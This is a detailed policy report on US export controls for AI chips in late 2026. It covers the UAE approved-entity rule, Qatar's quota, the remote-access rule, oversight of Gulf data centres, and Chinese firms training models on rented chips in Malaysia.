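The written rule requires an exporter to have a licence, or a specific exemption, to send a 3A090.a chip to any foreign country, but BIS mostly enforces the older rule based on country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also still enforces the rule on companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, as it stressed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which mainly concerns the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

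The legal basis for this policy is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remains legally in effect. GAO's decisions do not bind BIS, which has kept its policy.

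This matters most for Malaysia. An exporter who ships there without a licence relies on an enforcement policy that BIS could drop with another announcement. BIS would not have to write a new rule for Malaysia, only start enforcing the existing one. It has done that for one country, the UAE.

### Where each host stands

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the country groups. As of August 2026, they gave the following results for a 3A090.a chip.

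| Host | Country groups | Does the exporter need a licence, as BIS enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5, B | Yes, unless the recipient and every user are on an approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | B, D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Qatar | B, D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Malaysia | B | No, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Israel | A:6, B, D:2, D:3, D:4 | No, because A:6 outweighs D:4; same exception as Malaysia |
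| India | A:5, B | No; same exception as Malaysia |

Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman are in the same position as Saudi Arabia. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand are not in any D column, so their buyers are treated like Malaysia's. A developer who only wanted to avoid licences would therefore do better in South-East Asia or Brazil than in the Gulf, at least while the enforcement policy lasts. Some other restrictions apply everywhere. For example, an exporter who knows that the chips will help to build weapons of mass destruction needs a licence.

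### The first Gulf agreements

Two days after scrapping the diffusion rule, the Trump administration agreed a technology framework with the UAE. It came with a preliminary agreement to let the country import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The framework did not authorise any particular shipment, and exporters still needed licences. Officials argued over licences for companies such as G42, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

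The two national AI companies received their first big approvals on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a review of the Gulf agreements by a software company that works in the region.

G42's 35,000 chips were not enough to fill even the first phase of Stargate UAE. By the earlier estimates of power per chip, they would need between 67 and 109 MW of that phase's 200 MW. If G42 was to own the hardware, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it needed another licence or a change in the rules to fill the rest.

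### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in a Federal Register rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Freifeld noted that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that does not belong to the international export-control arrangements. BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States, including its help in the war with Iran.

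Being in A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE. According to a client note from the law firm Covington, BIS did this for 3A090.a chips by continuing to enforce the worldwide requirement left over from the diffusion rule, and for the weaker 3A090.b chips by amending the regulations to name the UAE.

It then made an exception for approved entities. An exporter needs no licence if the "ultimate consignee", meaning the party that takes final delivery, and all the end users are on the approved list. Parties that only pay for the chips or handle them on the way do not have to be on it. The list has three parts:

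- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. That includes large state-owned companies, such as the national oil company, and American developers not on the list, such as Anthropic. It may also include parts of G42. BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries but named only one G42 subsidiary besides Core42, so it is unclear whether Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, could take delivery of chips in its own name.

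The rule does not limit how many chips an approved entity may receive. G42 had a limit of 35,000 chips in November 2025, but eight months later the published regulation set no limit for it. The American companies' approvals also have no end date.

The American companies and the UAE government can also use a wider exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that G42 and Core42 cannot use it. Controls on dangerous uses and users still apply after approval, so an exporter needs a licence to supply chips for certain military purposes or to a Chinese-owned company in the UAE.

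Companies that are not on the list can apply to join it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within five more days. BIS will consider American security and foreign-policy interests and the applicant's record and ability to comply. The departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review export licences, have no formal role in the decision. For companies already on the list, there is nothing left to review. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement leaves no room for debate within the administration.

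The rule is also easy to reverse. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirements to consult the public and to wait before a change takes effect, so BIS could put this one into force the day it was released. A later administration could remove a company from the list, or close the list altogether, just as fast. That is a risk for a company planning to escape an American law by moving to Abu Dhabi, because it would need new chips every few years to keep up.

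### The approval that runs out in April 2027

G42 and Core42 have their approval only until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS expects them to become US companies by then, and wrote in its explanation of the rule that they will have to apply to keep their status if they don't. The binding text is a little stricter. Under it, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would apparently have to give notice even if both companies convert in time.

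It is unclear what they must do to become US companies because, as Morgan Lewis noted, the rule does not define the phrase. G42 might set up a parent company in Delaware, move its headquarters or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. These are very different steps for a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Selling a minority stake might not satisfy BIS.

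If the approval lapses, G42 would presumably keep the chips it already has, but exporters would need a licence for each new delivery. This would affect Stargate UAE after its first phase, since most of the chips for the full gigawatt are due after April 2027. OpenAI and Oracle are on the list with no end date, so either could take delivery instead, as long as G42 did not also count as a user of the hardware.

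Becoming a US company would solve G42's chip supply problem, but it would make the UAE less useful as a haven. A federal training ban that expressly applied to US companies abroad could then cover G42, the main Emirati AI company, as well as its American tenants. If G42 stays Emirati, Congress has less legal power over it, but it needs BIS approval for every new batch of chips.

### The dispute over MGX

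Most of the criticism of the July rule was about one sentence, in which BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers going to the UAE that involve MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. MGX is not on the approved list and still needs a licence for each transaction.

MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. Its issuer, World Liberty Financial, is affiliated with the Trump family, and the payment brought the new coin a lot of business.

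Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision corrupt. She said the Emirati royal behind both G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal. She also warned that sensitive technology could reach China. Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to explain the rule to Congress, and she and other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether the Emirati investments had influenced policy on chips and arms sales.

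The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment. In its announcement, the department attributed the upgrade to the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support in the war with Iran. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed what he called inaccurate commentary on the rule and argued that the UAE's higher status would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

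CNBC pointed out that nothing in the rule shows that the financial dealings influenced the decision, but a regulation would be unlikely to record such influence, so the question remains open. The more practical problem for anyone planning a data centre is that the UAE's privileges have become a partisan issue. A president who agreed with Warren could withdraw them, and a company that had moved its training to Abu Dhabi would then lose its supply of new chips.

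### Qatar's quota

Qatar got a quota rather than a rule like the UAE's, which Morgan Lewis had expected to become the template for other Gulf states. The November 2026 agreement caps Qatar at 300,000 chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qai and up to 200,000 for data centres that US companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

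By 7 December iFynx had found no confirmed sale. The department did not announce any change to Qatar's country groups, so exporters presumably still need an authorisation before they ship. The agreement also sets security requirements for chip access and customer checks, but Washington has not published the detailed terms.

Even so, the quota is more than eight times what G42 or Humain could buy under the November 2025 approvals. Qai's share alone would provide the 100,000 chips needed for the 90-day run worked out earlier, if those chips are comparable to the GB300 and Qai puts them all in one place. The other two thirds would be less useful to a haven, because the companies operating those chips have headquarters, staff and assets in the United States, where prosecutors could reach them if Congress banned the training.

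Saudi Arabia has no approved list like the UAE's and no published quota of that size. Humain's planned 27,000 Nvidia chips would fit within its 2025 authorisation, but the hundreds of thousands more it wants would need new approvals from Washington.

### Two orders from Abu Dhabi

Two imaginary orders show how the July rule works. Suppose Core42 orders 10,000 GB300 chips for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, for delivery in February 2027. The exporter first classifies the chips. They score far above 4,800, so they belong in 3A090.a, even though they will arrive inside servers. The exporter then checks the destination. The UAE is in A:5, but BIS enforces a licence requirement there, so the exporter must also check who will receive and use the chips.

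Core42 will do both, and it is on the approved list for AI chips. But if it planned to install 2,000 of the chips at the national oil company for that company's own use, the oil company would be an end user. The approval of government agencies does not cover it because it is a state-owned corporation, so the exporter would need a licence for at least that part of the order.

Finally, the exporter looks for signs of a forbidden use, such as training a model for the Chinese military. If it finds none, it can ship the chips without a licence. But it will need a licence if delivery is delayed to May 2027 and BIS has not renewed Core42's approval.

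The exporter does not have to ask at any stage whether the training would be legal in the United States. The 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations, the trigger for the Sanders–Casar pause, in about 13 days. If Congress passed the pause, BIS could add a condition to the approved list to keep chips from companies that violate the pause, but the current rule has no such condition.

Suppose an Emirati-owned start-up in the same city, which is not on the list, orders 500 of the same chips. The classification and destination are the same, but the exporter now needs a licence. The application must include a purchase order, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, so the start-up must decide what to buy before it knows whether the sale will be allowed. Unlike MGX, it also has no promise from BIS of a favourable review.

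The start-up could instead apply to join the approved list. It would have an answer within about five weeks, but BIS has set no deadline for adding successful applicants. A young company may also struggle to show the compliance record that BIS wants. All this is for a fairly small cluster of 500 GB300s, which would take almost nine months to reach 10^25 operations at the same efficiency as in the earlier example.

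Renting would probably be easier for the start-up. Core42, Microsoft and the other approved companies can bring in chips without a licence and sell computing time on them. BIS has generally treated renting a computer over a network as a service, not as an export of the chips inside it, so the start-up would not normally need its own licence. Its provider would still have to follow any rules the US government has set for checking customers.

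## What the chip agreements control after delivery

BIS can stop a shipment of chips before it leaves, but a training run on those chips starts months later and abroad. By then the operator is bound by export rules, licence conditions and private contracts. The export rules are public, but the licence conditions and contracts for the Gulf are mostly secret.

Some export rules still apply after delivery. BIS's controls on resale also cover a change in a chip's end user or end use, even if the chip stays in place.

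### Access to the building and the network

The U.S. Department of Commerce described the newest Gulf terms in two sentences when it announced Qatar's quota in November 2026. It mentioned "rigorous security requirements" on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, similar to those in earlier deals in the region, and said BIS would monitor compliance. Physical access means who may enter the halls and handle the servers, and remote access means who may use them over a network. Know-your-customer rules require the operator to find out who its customers are and, usually, who owns them.

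The terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia are known mainly from reports and forecasts. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chavez (2025) expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights. A month later the US government approved the first large sales to G42 and Humain, but it did not publish the conditions. It is still unclear what records the operators must keep, how often inspectors may visit and what would count as a breach.

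Two published American programmes suggest what such conditions look like. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires exporters selling Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China to certify that the buyer has shown sufficient security procedures. The other is the validated end-user programme, which BIS extended to data centres in October 2024. Once an operator proves that it meets strict physical and cybersecurity standards, exporters can supply it without a separate licence for each order, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The operator must also accept inspections and report on how it uses the data centre. The programme is voluntary, and Chavez found no Gulf operator in it.

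### The remote-access rule

In November 2026 BIS published its first detailed rule on who may use chips over a network. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to such a data centre. If the data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence.

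The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the score that BIS uses to classify single chips, added up over all the chips that serve those customers:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The GB300 scores at least 40,000, so its limit is at most 300 chips. A customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network.

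Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS cannot switch off the chips they already have, so it threatens those that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions".

The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule and ended Malaysia's licence-free status. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or a subsidiary of one and the exporter files reports.

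Following an executive order, American officials now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The "SI Partnership" with Qatar is therefore an ordinary chip deal and has no special connection with the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

### The Microsoft–G42 assurances

Outsiders know most about the safeguards in Microsoft's April 2024 deal with G42, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a seat on G42's board. The safeguards are in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, though both governments had a say in it. Neither company has released the text, but Chavez, who has led public policy teams at Google Cloud and Microsoft, pieced together its contents from public statements and press reports.

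The companies promise to obey US export law, raise their security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft has said that G42 would check its customers to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", a separately locked and isolated area inside the larger data centre for the chips and model weights, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built one.

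Microsoft can enforce its agreement with G42 by seeking financial penalties and taking disputes to arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. But if both companies wanted to carry out a training run that worried the US government, neither would have a reason to start a case, and the government would have to rely on its own powers.

G42 also cut some Chinese ties that the contract did not require it to cut. It removed Huawei equipment, screened its business partners against American blacklists and gave up its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Those stakes went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same national security adviser who chairs G42, so the investments remained under much the same control.

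The agreement seems to apply only where Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside G42's data centres. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, and none appears to have become public since.

### American operators, inspectors and model weights

US control over the chips after delivery depends heavily on who runs the machines day to day. An American operator has the passwords and usage records, and it must obey US government orders. In Stargate UAE, G42 provides the building and probably the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems and cloud software. Amazon plans a similar role in Saudi Arabia, and American companies will operate the data centres that receive two thirds of Qatar's chips. Humain expects to own and run its Nvidia clusters itself, so the US government would have much less ability to monitor or control how they are used.

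BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities to catch smugglers, according to the Federal Register rule of July 2026. An officer can count servers and compare serial numbers with shipping records, but would need access to a customer's software or very detailed usage records to find out what the customer is training. Chavez warns that even the validated end-user programme might not show the US government clearly how operators allocate their chips or train models. No single American agency is responsible for monitoring the use of American AI technology abroad.

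Export law protects model weights even less. The diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included a control on weights, but BIS never enforced that control and formally removed it in November 2026. A developer that trains in Abu Dhabi therefore no longer faces a specific American licence requirement for sending its weights there or bringing them home. Their main protections are contracts and the developer's wish to keep its product from competitors.

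Some security researchers doubt that this is enough. Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND told the AI newsletter Transformer in late 2024 that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, agreed, partly because US intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

### Who may use the chips, and what they may train

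The published Gulf terms cover who may own the chips, enter the building and use the network. None of them limits the size or method of a training run by an approved user, so OpenAI could train a model in Abu Dhabi with 10^27 operations, or use the cluster to let one model design its successor, without breaking them.

The official explanations suggest this is deliberate. BIS (2026) said the remote-access rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morgan Lewis noted that BIS justified the UAE's better status partly by Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology. The remote-access rule does discuss dangerous uses of AI, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the exporter or the data centre needs a licence once a Chinese company's share of the computing power passes 300 GB300s, while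 an approved American company could use 100,000 for the same work without anyone needing a licence.

The controls on dangerous uses and users, in part 744 of the export regulations, still bind approved entities. An exporter counts as knowing of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. A project to train a model for designing biological weapons would therefore be covered, even at G42. A general-purpose model that might also give a terrorist useful advice would normally not be covered, because nobody is training it for that purpose. The July rule loosened these controls slightly by lifting some restrictions on missile-related uses in the UAE.

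In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS also warned companies that training AI models for customers from China and other D:5 countries may itself require a licence if the companies know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The remote-access rule also distinguishes by purpose. It lets Chinese companies use any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, because BIS does not consider such software the same kind of threat. If BIS can exempt one kind of computing, it could presumably restrict another, such as training runs above 10^26 operations or research on AI self-improvement.

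The secret licences might already contain such a limit, but this seems unlikely. The US government has been keen to advertise its security conditions in its announcements, but it has never mentioned a restriction on training. It would also be odd for the Trump administration to forbid training in Abu Dhabi that it allows and encourages in Texas.

### Washington's means of pressure

If a host allowed a training run that Washington wanted to stop, the simplest response would be to refuse further chips. BIS can do this quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter, effective immediately, requiring the company to get a licence to sell its best chips to China. But a refusal would not affect chips already installed, so it would hurt the UAE badly in early 2027, when most of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is still empty, and much less once the campus is full.

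The US government could apply the same pressure by letting an approval lapse. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

Cutting off support would gradually affect the existing cluster, because operators need replacement parts, software updates and sometimes the manufacturer's engineers. BIS has shown that it believes it can regulate this support. Its May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies allowed law-abiding data-centre operators to go on using and servicing chips "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If BIS withdrew that kind of permission, a well-prepared operator could still run its existing software and use up its spare parts, so the effects might take months to appear.

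The fastest measure would be an order to the American companies that run the systems. They could close accounts and shut down cloud software within hours. Something similar happened in July 2025, when Microsoft suddenly suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

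A Gulf government could respond more forcefully, because the buildings and many of the chips are on its soil and belong to its own companies. Chavez warns that control over physical assets may eventually outweigh American influence. G42 could wipe the servers, install other software and start again. This would probably take weeks or months, depending on how many of the engineers stayed. But G42 could not continue an American company's training run if the weights were encrypted and the company kept the keys.

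The US government can threaten the host's wider economy as well as its chip supply. In the remote-access rule, BIS lists import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower export status and blacklisting of the people and companies involved as possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats concern Chinese access, but a future administration could use the same measures against a host that tolerated banned training. Their effect would depend on how much the host wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

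The Gulf states also have leverage. Their money helps finance American AI companies, and Chavez worries that this could influence US policy and export decisions. If OpenAI depended on Abu Dhabi for much of its computing power, an order to shut down the campus would also damage one of the most valuable companies in the United States.

### What a host could still do after a cut-off

The earlier example of 100,000 GB300 chips gives a sense of the time available. Suppose Washington stops all deliveries, spare parts and support on the day a training run begins, and the host has enough electricity and competent staff to keep the cluster going.

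Some chips would fail and could not be replaced. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded about 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% would fail in a year. The permanent loss would probably be lower, since technicians can repair or restart some failed chips.

| Time after the cut-off | Total operations the cluster could perform | State of the cluster |
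|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 10^25, the trigger for the Sanders–Casar pause | No noticeable change |
| 13 days | 10^26, the frontier threshold in California and New York | No noticeable change |
| 90 days | Nearly 7 × 10^26 | About 2% of the chips lost |
| 1 year | About 2.6 × 10^27 | About 9% lost; software out of date |
| 3 years | About 7 × 10^27 | About a quarter lost; chips several generations old |

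By the end of the first year, the host could have trained a model using roughly as much computing power as was used to train some of the best models of late 2026. A cut-off is therefore a poor way to stop a training run that has already started. It works better as a threat against a country that wants to keep expanding its computing capacity.

The threat of cutting off new chips is strongest while other countries are adding computing power. If the computing power of the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about thirty-five-fold in three years, and a host without new chips will fall far behind. But a ban or a long pause in the United States would slow that growth. If nobody else were allowed to train larger models, a host with an ageing cluster would have much less to lose from a cut-off, and the chips it already had would become more valuable.

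Washington might also find out about a training run too late. No published Gulf term requires anyone to notify BIS of a planned run, and 13 days is not long for officials to notice one, work out what it is and agree on a response.

### Adding terms on the training itself

The most direct remedy would be to write the purpose of training into the agreements. Chavez proposes three levels of control. An agreement between governments would set the main limits, such as how much computing power the host may have and which uses are forbidden. Standard rules, like those of the validated end-user programme, would apply to every large data centre. Contracts between companies would apply the rules to daily operations. Operators would also sign "use-case attestations", formal statements of how they intend to use the chips.

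These proposals are mainly about military use, surveillance and leaks to China. But the same documents could include a promise not to do training that would be illegal in the United States, or not to start a training run above 10^26 operations without BIS's consent. BIS could add either condition to the UAE's approved list. The administration is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, though it has shown no interest in extending the rule beyond Chinese access.

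Chavez also worries about what he calls drift. An operator might begin with 100,000 licensed chips, add a few thousand, then a new building and more power, until the site is much larger than anything American officials reviewed. No single step would be big enough to trigger a new review. The July 2026 rule has made this easier in the UAE, because approved entities can now add chips without a numerical limit. A term that required a new review at, say, every additional 50,000 chips would restore some control.

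A promise about training is worth little unless someone can check it. Developers or data-centre operators could be required to report large runs in advance, including the expected dates, the number of operations, a general description of the training data, the security measures and the model's expected abilities. Operators can check part of this without reading a customer's data, because they know how many chips the customer is using and for how long. A customer that keeps 30,000 chips busy on one connected job for weeks is probably training a large model. Breaches of a ban on self-improvement research would be harder to detect, because the smaller experiments involved can look like ordinary work.

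The United States has tried something similar before. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed the rule for cloud companies in January 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order a year later.

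### Chips that verify their location

Congress has paid more attention to location verification, a technical measure. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill to require it in exported AI chips. A server at a known location exchanges signed messages with the chip and measures the delay. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind for its customers in 2025.

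Location verification would help against smuggling, but it would not prevent a banned run in an approved data centre, because the chips would correctly report that they were in Abu Dhabi. Stopping the run would require another feature, such as one that runs the chips at full speed only if they have a regularly renewed code from the manufacturer. That would give the US government a way to disable the chips, which it now lacks. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. Gulf governments would also have good reason to hesitate before spending tens of billions of dollars on machines that a foreign official could disable.

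### Objections from the hosts and in Washington

Host governments could object to any of these terms on grounds of sovereignty. They are paying for the data centres, and Saudi officials have described Humain's planned Nvidia cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models. If Washington had to approve large training runs, it would have a say over those models. Chavez would address this objection by letting close allies help write the standards and share the inspections. The Gulf states have already accepted limits on their customers and suppliers in return for chips, so a narrow limit on very large runs might be negotiable. It would be much easier to defend if the United States had the same limit at home.

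Strict terms could also drive hosts towards China. Companies such as Huawei and Alibaba do not wait for American decisions and may ask fewer questions, which is why Chavez wants any new system to work quickly. Transformer raised the same concern about blocking sales altogether, and suggested supplying chips with conditions. Tim Fist of IFP thought this could grow into a multilateral "chips-for-peace" system. For now, Huawei cannot easily replace Nvidia in a project of Stargate UAE's size, because it makes far fewer advanced chips and Chinese companies want most of them. The US can therefore set fairly demanding terms today, but this advantage will shrink if Chinese production grows.

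BIS may also lack the people to enforce anything more complicated. Chavez describes shortages of specialised staff across the licensing and enforcement agencies, and recommends more technical experts at BIS and dedicated AI officers in important embassies. Reporting large runs would add relatively little work, since only a handful of sites in the Gulf will have tens of thousands of chips in the next few years. Inspecting those sites would take more people. Independent auditors could do some of the inspections and American operators could do more, but the operators would then be policing their own customers or, in OpenAI's case, itself.

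## Chinese companies training models in Malaysia and other third countries

Since October 2022 Chinese AI companies have not been able to import the best American chips without a licence, which they had little hope of getting. Several of the largest responded by training models in South-East Asia, where they could rent the same chips. This arrangement is the closest thing so far to a real training haven. It is now under threat because in November 2026 the US government moved to stop it and Malaysia, the main host, cooperated.

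### How the rental works

The arrangement works because one company owns the chips and another uses them. Until November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to supply chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located, but in practice needed none to supply a Malaysian or Singaporean operator in Johor. A Chinese developer would sign a contract to rent computing power from such an operator, which could borrow against the contract. The operator then bought servers from a manufacturer and installed them in its own building or in a rented hall.

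The developer's engineers could load their data and supervise the run from China, then copy the weights back at the end. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) explains that the model could then answer users' questions on chips made in China. Those chips are weaker, but answering questions is less demanding than training.

American law allowed this because BIS had decided in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. It confirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a customer in Shanghai, even though shipping the chips to that customer would have required a licence.

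Running a data centre in Malaysia also cost 30% less than in Singapore, according to Alex Liew, who chaired the Malaysian tech trade association PIKOM. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) reports his estimate. Liew said that Chinese companies were by then mainly interested in data centres for training AI models and storing the data those models generated.

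### The known cases

In one of the first cases to become public, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. Their employer had rented about 300 servers, a fairly small cluster. If each server held eight H100-generation chips, the usual number, the cluster would have needed about four months to reach 10^25 operations. In June Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

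By November 2025 much larger companies were doing the same. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* describes a Financial Times report that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in South-East Asia, and that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was training its Doubao models there, both on chips leased from non-Chinese operators. TechSpot noted that, according to the newspaper's sources, work had shifted abroad steadily since April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls. That change stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

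The Financial Times also reported that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was still training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips early. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so companies that wanted to train on their customers' data also had to do that training in China.

The largest plan to become public dates from March 2026. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia for about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles them with Nvidia chips. But Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. At the planned price per chip, that would be roughly 1,400 chips, or 4% of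 the planned total.

At the efficiency assumed in the earlier example, the full cluster of 36,000 B200s could have performed 10^25 operations in about four days and 2.2 × 10^26 in 90 days. The 90-day total is probably well below what developers used for the best models of late 2026, but it is 22 times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause.

Alibaba had closer ties to the operator of the chips it used in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre. Reuters found in Singapore business filings that an Alibaba subsidiary had helped to finance Speedmatrix (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). The licence requirement depended on where a buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a loan from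 a Chinese company would probably not have triggered it.

The Wall Street Journal reported a similar case in Indonesia in November 2025. The telecoms company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, and arranged to rent them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

The Gulf was harder for Chinese companies to use because Washington had applied pressure there before large chip deliveries began. The Decoder points out that this pressure led G42 to divest from Chinese companies, including ByteDance. US officials could insist on this because G42 needed their permission to buy chips. An operator in Johor did not need permission, so US officials had no comparable chance to set conditions there.

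Smuggling chips into China is a separate problem from training models abroad, although some of the same companies have been linked to both. Once smuggled chips are in China, the US government has no practical control over them. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled chips, which would mean it was not relying only on its stockpile. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say a substantial portion reached China. None of the three has been convicted.

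### Malaysia's permit and the American draft rule

U.S. and Malaysian officials at first worried mainly about chips leaving Malaysia. By March 2025, Washington was pressing the Malaysian government to track shipments of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules on data centres, according to Fortune (2025).

In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand in order to prevent smuggling. The department did not issue the rule at the time, but the draft may have led Malaysia to act sooner.

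On 14 July Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit, and to give at least 30 days' notice, before exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. The permit requirement gave officials a clear legal basis for stopping a shipment to China, but it did not cover chips that stayed in Johor and were used by a customer in Beijing. ByteDance's plan with Aolani became public eight months later.

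### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address rental directly by giving the Commerce Department authority to regulate access to restricted technology over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, AsiaOne reported. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it lapses if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, though a new version would presumably have wide support.

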